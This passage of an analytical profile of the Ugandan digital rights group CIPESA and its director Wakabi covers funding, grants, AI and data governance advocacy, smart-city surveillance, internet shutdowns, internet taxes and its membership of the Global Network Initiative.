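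In April 2019 CIPESA set up the Africa Digital Rights Fund to make small grants to groups that larger donors tend to miss. In 2023 the fund gave 70,000 dollars to seven organisations, including a Tanzanian group that helps women politicians to be more visible online. The next year it gave 134,000 dollars to ten organisations, chosen from 130 applicants.

CIPESA reported in 2023 that the fund had awarded grants to 55 beneficiaries across 39 countries, but in 2026 it gave the totals as 67 organisations in 24 countries. The 2023 figure probably counts the countries where grantees worked, and the 2026 figure those where they are based. In one place, the 2023 report does describe the 39 as countries where grantees worked.

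### Staff and funding

CIPESA's income more than doubled from 2,753,340 dollars in 2023, a record at the time, to 5,937,168 dollars in 2024. It hired five staff in 2023 and three in 2024. Its team page lists 19 people but is not fully up to date, since it leaves out a driver hired in 2024.

One of the new donors in 2023 was the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for the Your Rights Activity, a Ugandan project large enough to need its own director, who came from outside CIPESA. In 2024, according to CIPESA's *Annual Report 2024*, the project produced 44 radio talk shows and ten social justice campaigns, checked the digital security of 18 organisations and helped lawyers prepare the challenge to the Computer Misuse Act. CIPESA's published accounts for the two years give only total income, so they don't show how much of the increase came from USAID.

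Most of CIPESA's other supporters are foundations and international organisations, including the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundation and UNESCO. CIPESA has also worked with Facebook, whose conduct it monitors. CIPESA's *Building a Robust Data Protection Regime in Senegal* (2020) reports that the two ran a workshop with the Senegalese group Jonction in February 2020 on a data protection bill that would apply to firms that handle personal data. This connection is relevant to readers of CIPESA's work on platforms, although nothing suggests that Facebook influenced the recommendations.

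The best-documented grant is 400,000 dollars over 24 months from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, awarded on 4 August 2022. Spread evenly, at 200,000 dollars a year, it would have come to about 7% of CIPESA's income in 2023. The money was for general operating support, so CIPESA could spend it on salaries or rent, which project grants often do not cover.

The grant was one of several that the Hewlett Foundation made to strengthen African institutions working on data governance, the rules for how governments and companies collect, share and protect data. In its grant record, *Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa* (2022), Hewlett calls CIPESA "a leading center for research and analysis". CIPESA had long used almost the same words about itself, so the grant is stronger evidence of Hewlett's confidence than the praise is, especially as the foundation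 has funded CIPESA more than once.

At the end of 2024, CIPESA described "an increasingly constrained donor environment" and planned to seek a wider range of donors and multi-year grants. The United States closed USAID during 2025. CIPESA acknowledged "significant shifts in the global funding landscape" in its announcement *Annual Report 2025 Highlights Agility in A Changing Funding and Policy Landscape*. The announcement does not mention USAID or give an income figure, so the size of any loss is unknown.

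### Data governance and AI since 2025

The clearest results of CIPESA's recent work are in data governance. It helped Lesotho and Liberia write national policies based on an African Union framework, and consulted more than 300 people in the two countries. Both countries validated their policies in 2025, which means that those involved endorsed the texts. It will take longer to see whether ministries follow them. CIPESA also trained 191 regulators, judges and others, in programmes that extended to Rwanda and Madagascar.

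Some of its research that year examined how the press covers digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as national digital identity. Researchers analysed 680 stories published in 2024 by 28 news outlets in seven countries. They also interviewed people with knowledge of the field, according to CIPESA's *Safeguarding African Democracies Against AI-Driven Disinformation* (2025).

AI is a newer and smaller part of CIPESA's work. In a 2024 briefing, CIPESA noted that African countries had AI strategies but no AI-specific laws, and that the nearest protection was often a rule on automated decisions in a data protection law. In 2026 it sent recommendations to the task force drafting Uganda's national AI strategy. The Uganda Revenue Authority already used AI to flag risky customs declarations, and lenders used automated systems to score people who borrowed by phone.

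CIPESA asked for independent oversight of high-risk systems, a way for people to seek redress, and compulsory human rights assessments before AI was used in areas such as health, policing and tax. It also wanted public money for local research, so that Uganda would not just supply raw data to foreign companies. CIPESA says its research has "shaped submissions" to draft AI strategies in Kenya and Uganda. Submissions are only advice, and it is not known how much of that advice either government has accepted.

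On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's regulator ordered another internet shutdown, which lasted almost five days. The order exempted banks' core systems and hospitals, but the shutdown cut off delivery services, online shops and digital health providers. CIPESA estimated the loss to the economy at 59.7 billion shillings, or about 16 million dollars. It used the Cost of Internet Shutdown Tool, an online calculator that CIPESA says draws on a method it developed in 2018.

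## Wakabi as executive director, and roles in other organisations

### Appointment and duties

Wakabi became executive director sometime between 2007, when Bagiire was still speaking for CIPESA, and September 2016, but no known source gives the exact date.

His previous post is nearly as unclear. He signed one paper as a research associate in 2009 or later. In its 2016 profile, CIPESA said he had "led and coordinated" ICT policy research in several countries and would continue to lead it as director. The file name of his photograph there includes "coordinator-ict-policy-research", so he may have been the research coordinator before his promotion, though a file name is weak evidence of a job title.

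The same profile gives his two main duties as leading research and getting campaigners for online rights to work together. He also still took part in research himself. Marchant, Ormson and colleagues listed him and two others from CIPESA in the research team for a 2017 report on internet freedom in East Africa. The team compared five countries' laws and practices with nine principles from the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, drawn up by civil society groups in 2014. In Burundi, for example, the constitution guaranteed free expression, but a 2015 law required journalists to have a diploma or two years' experience, and the regulator ordered mobile operators to block Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp that April.

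The researchers also held 39 interviews with civil society organisations about digital threats, and ran software that detects blocked websites. Civil war prevented both kinds of fieldwork in South Sudan. The credits do not list individual contributions, so Wakabi's share of the work is unknown.

As director, he also speaks for CIPESA about funding. After the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, he said that "anchor institutions such as CIPESA have lost funding" and that smaller groups had suffered as a result. Kalemera quoted him in *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits*, which announced emergency grants from the Africa Digital Rights Fund. In an earlier CIPESA survey about the cuts, more than 90% of organisations were unsure whether they could keep operating beyond two months. Three American foundations, Skoll, Wellspring and Ford, paid for the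 grants.

In April 2026 the fund awarded 320,000 dollars to 18 projects, chosen from a record 430 applications. Wakabi said the number reflected "the changing funding landscape" (Kalemera, 2026). The cuts probably explain part of the increase, since the last open round before them drew only 130 applications. But the two rounds before that drew 280 and 283, so the number already varied widely. Two internal committees and a panel of outside experts review the applications, so Wakabi does not choose the winners alone.

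CIPESA has kept raising money for itself too. The Mott Foundation, another American charity, gave it 200,000 dollars for 2026 and 2027. It is unclear how much of this fundraising Wakabi does personally.

Even less is publicly recorded about his own dealings with governments and technology companies. A speaker for the European Union's diplomatic service praised Namibia's ICT ministry for working with CIPESA on the 2025 forum (EEAS, *12th Edition of the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, 2025). No known account describes any part Wakabi played in arranging that collaboration. His known statements about companies mostly concern partnerships that include them or the surveillance equipment they sell.

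### Surveillance and AI

Wakabi set out his views on surveillance most fully in an April 2026 interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. IPS's *AI* (2026) carried the text. The interview covered a study of "smart city" systems in 11 African countries that the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain had published the month before. These systems link street cameras to a command centre, where software can recognise faces and number plates. IDS described Wakabi as a co-author of the study, while CIVICUS described him as a co-editor.

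The researchers found that the 11 governments had spent at least 2 billion dollars, mostly on Chinese products. Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya accounted for more than half. According to the IDS text in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the real total is higher because surveillance budgets are often secret and the researchers had no figures for two of the countries.

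Wakabi based his argument on a test from human rights law, which allows a government to limit privacy for security only if the measure is legal, necessary and proportionate. He said these systems failed on all three counts because none of the 11 countries had laws capable of balancing security against rights, no compelling evidence showed that the cameras had achieved their stated purpose, and the cameras watched whole populations continuously instead of targeting suspects.

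He was also worried that activists and journalists who know a camera can identify them stay away from protests for fear of later arrest and begin to censor themselves. The way governments buy the equipment makes abuse harder to detect. Chinese companies often sell cameras, software, training and maintenance as one package, with loans from state-linked banks, and parliaments rarely learn who can see the data.

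Wakabi wanted laws restricting facial recognition and other AI tools, independent human rights assessments before any purchase, open procurement, and oversight by courts and parliaments, but he did not demand a ban. He also asked exporting countries to control sales more strictly. These are his only known personal statements on AI policy, since the advice on Uganda's AI strategy came from CIPESA as an organisation.

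The Ugandan police have argued the opposite. In 2019, when violent crime was rising fast, they were installing a $126 million camera system from the Chinese company Huawei. BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) gives police figures of 4,497 homicides in 2018, nearly double the number five years earlier, and 202 kidnappings for ransom, eight times as many as in 2017. Detectives were scarce and relied heavily on interviewing witnesses. Charles Twine, a police spokesperson, hoped footage would show who had committed a crime, how they had done it, and which way they had gone.

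Another police spokesman, Fred Enanga, said the cameras were "already transforming modern-day policing", according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Huawei claimed that crime had fallen by 46% in the part of Kenya where it had installed a similar system. Kenyan police reports show smaller reductions in Nairobi.

Wakabi told CIVICUS that surveillance in the countries studied far exceeded any actual or perceived threat. The police figures weaken that claim, because a near doubling of homicides is a serious threat, but they don't show that cameras reduce homicides. Herbert Karugaba, who spent 17 years as a police investigator in Uganda, called the system "money down the drain" because the police were badly paid and had little training in investigation. One Ugandan advocacy group gave the police its own footage of a 2016 robbery in which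 a guard was killed. Months later, the police told the group that they had lost the file.

The evidence that governments use the cameras against their opponents is uneven. Wakabi said without qualification that Uganda and Zimbabwe were using facial recognition to suppress dissent. A month earlier, IDS had said only that critics feared such targeting in Zimbabwe. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". Even if the allegations are true, they are about hacking messages, not using street cameras.

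### Internet shutdowns

Wakabi's known remarks on internet shutdowns date from 2017, when CIPESA published a method for estimating what shutdowns cost. The method counted lost earnings in the digital economy and lost government revenue, and tried to include damage to informal traders, supply chains and investors' confidence. CIPESA estimated that ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa had lost at least 235 million dollars over 236 days of disruption since 2015, or about 1 million dollars a day. CIPESA later dated the method to 2018, but AFP had covered the report in September 2017, in *Government internet shutdowns cost Africa dear* (2017).

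In Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa’s economies*, Wakabi suggested that shutdowns were spreading partly because the people who ordered them were "unaware of the full magnitude and consequences". He also argued that shutdowns harm the economy and prevent normal order rather than keep a country stable.

Uganda's internet shutdown of January 2026 suggests that better estimates of the harm have not made governments more reluctant to order shutdowns, so ignorance is probably not the main cause. The regulator exempted hospitals and banks, which suggests that it understood some of the harm and went ahead anyway.

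Katusiime (2026) reported in *The cost of Uganda's internet shutdown* that the regulator said it wanted to curb misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. Wakabi's 2017 argument partly addresses the point about violence, but an estimate of economic losses does not answer a government that puts control of an election first. In an unsigned statement, CIPESA cited the Uganda Law Society's view that the regulator may block communications only after a state of emergency has been formally declared, and no one had declared one. Wakabi has made no known statement of his own on the 2026 shutdown.

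### Taxes on internet use

There is no known statement by Wakabi on the social media tax that Uganda introduced in 2018. The closest is a 2009 article in which he and Alan Finlay argued that the government's taxes on telephone users were harming access for the poor.

Ugandan officials gave several reasons for the 2018 tax. Vincent Semura of the tax authority said people were using internet data to communicate, which cost the telephone companies and the government revenue. The government also said it needed money to extend the internet to rural areas. President Museveni complained that young people spent too long on WhatsApp and spread false information.

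After a year the tax had brought in 17% of the expected revenue, according to Deutsche Welle's *Uganda: One year of social media tax* (2019), and Semura admitted that many people were avoiding it with VPNs. The regulator reported that the number of internet users had fallen by up to 3 million. In 2021 the government replaced the tax with a 12% tax on internet data, as Mwesigwa explained in an article for CIPESA.

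These results support the argument that Wakabi and Finlay made nine years before the tax began, because the tax reduced the number of users without raising much money. The tax on data is harder to avoid, since people who use a VPN also have to buy data. But it makes everything people do online more expensive, including the eParticipation that Wakabi wanted to encourage.

### The Global Network Initiative

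CIPESA joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2018. Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded GNI in 2008 to decide how companies should respond when governments ask them to censor users or hand over users' data. Member companies commit to principles on free expression and privacy. For example, they should interpret such demands narrowly and ask for the legal basis. Independent assessors periodically review each company, and GNI's board then judges whether the company is making a good-faith effort to apply the principles.

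Civil society members support the same principles, contribute their knowledge of particular countries and have seats on the board. In its announcement, the Global Network Initiative said it would benefit from CIPESA's legal and policy expertise and ability to bring people together. The initiative was also trying to recruit more members from outside richer countries.

CIPESA hoped to meet companies and experts and play a larger part in global discussions. Wakabi said that membership would bring "more skills and knowledge" and help CIPESA "to influence the perceptions and actions of relevant African actors". He did not mention changing the companies' behaviour, although CIPESA was already publishing analyses of companies' openness about their conduct.

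Critics have long complained that GNI lacks force, as it is voluntary and cannot fine a company or overrule a government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after revelations about US mass surveillance. The foundation argued that secret government orders prevented companies from being frank with the other members, so it could no longer vouch for what they said about users' privacy.

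The weakness is greatest where a government has direct power over a company. Ugandan operators need licences from the regulator that ordered the 2026 shutdown, and a voluntary promise to respect free expression could not have cancelled that order. Membership can still help before a crisis, for instance by giving a group in Kampala a contact inside a company when the authorities demand a user's details. There is no public example of CIPESA using its membership this way.

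CIPESA was still a GNI member in October 2025, when GNI's managing director wrote about that year's forum. *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025* (Hickok, 2025) listed corporate accountability among the subjects discussed there. The forum therefore gives GNI an African audience, one of the things it had hoped to gain from CIPESA.

### Personal posts and CIPESA's affiliations

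Wakabi's biographies from CIPESA and re:publica mention research with African, international and other partners, but no board seats, advisory posts or fellowships of his own. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so he may have held such positions, but none can be confirmed.

The known affiliations are these:

| Organisation | Connection | Date | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative | Member | Since 2018 | CIPESA |
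| GNI and Internews, a media development charity | Fellow | 2019 | CIPESA |
| Internet Society | Cooperation agreement | August 2021 | CIPESA |
| Association for Progressive Communications | Member | By 2025 | CIPESA |
| African Digital Rights Network | Contributor to the smart city study | 2026 | Wakabi |

GNI's member page lists the 2019 fellowship under CIPESA without naming anyone, although a fellowship would normally go to a person. The African Digital Rights Network is a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics. IDS, which convenes it, said that people from the network wrote the smart city study, so Wakabi is probably a member, though not necessarily an officer. APC called CIPESA a member in a notice about the 2025 forum.

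The agreement with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open and secure internet, formalised a relationship that was almost ten years old. The two organisations had worked on guidelines for protecting personal data in Africa and had opposed internet shutdowns. Nyoh (2021), in *A Partnership to Advance Digital Rights and Internet Development in Africa*, wrote that they would now share knowledge, do joint research and campaign together on subjects such as encryption. Wakabi said that progress depended on "multi-sector partnerships that leverage varied expertise". The announcement included no budget, deadline or target by which to judge the results.
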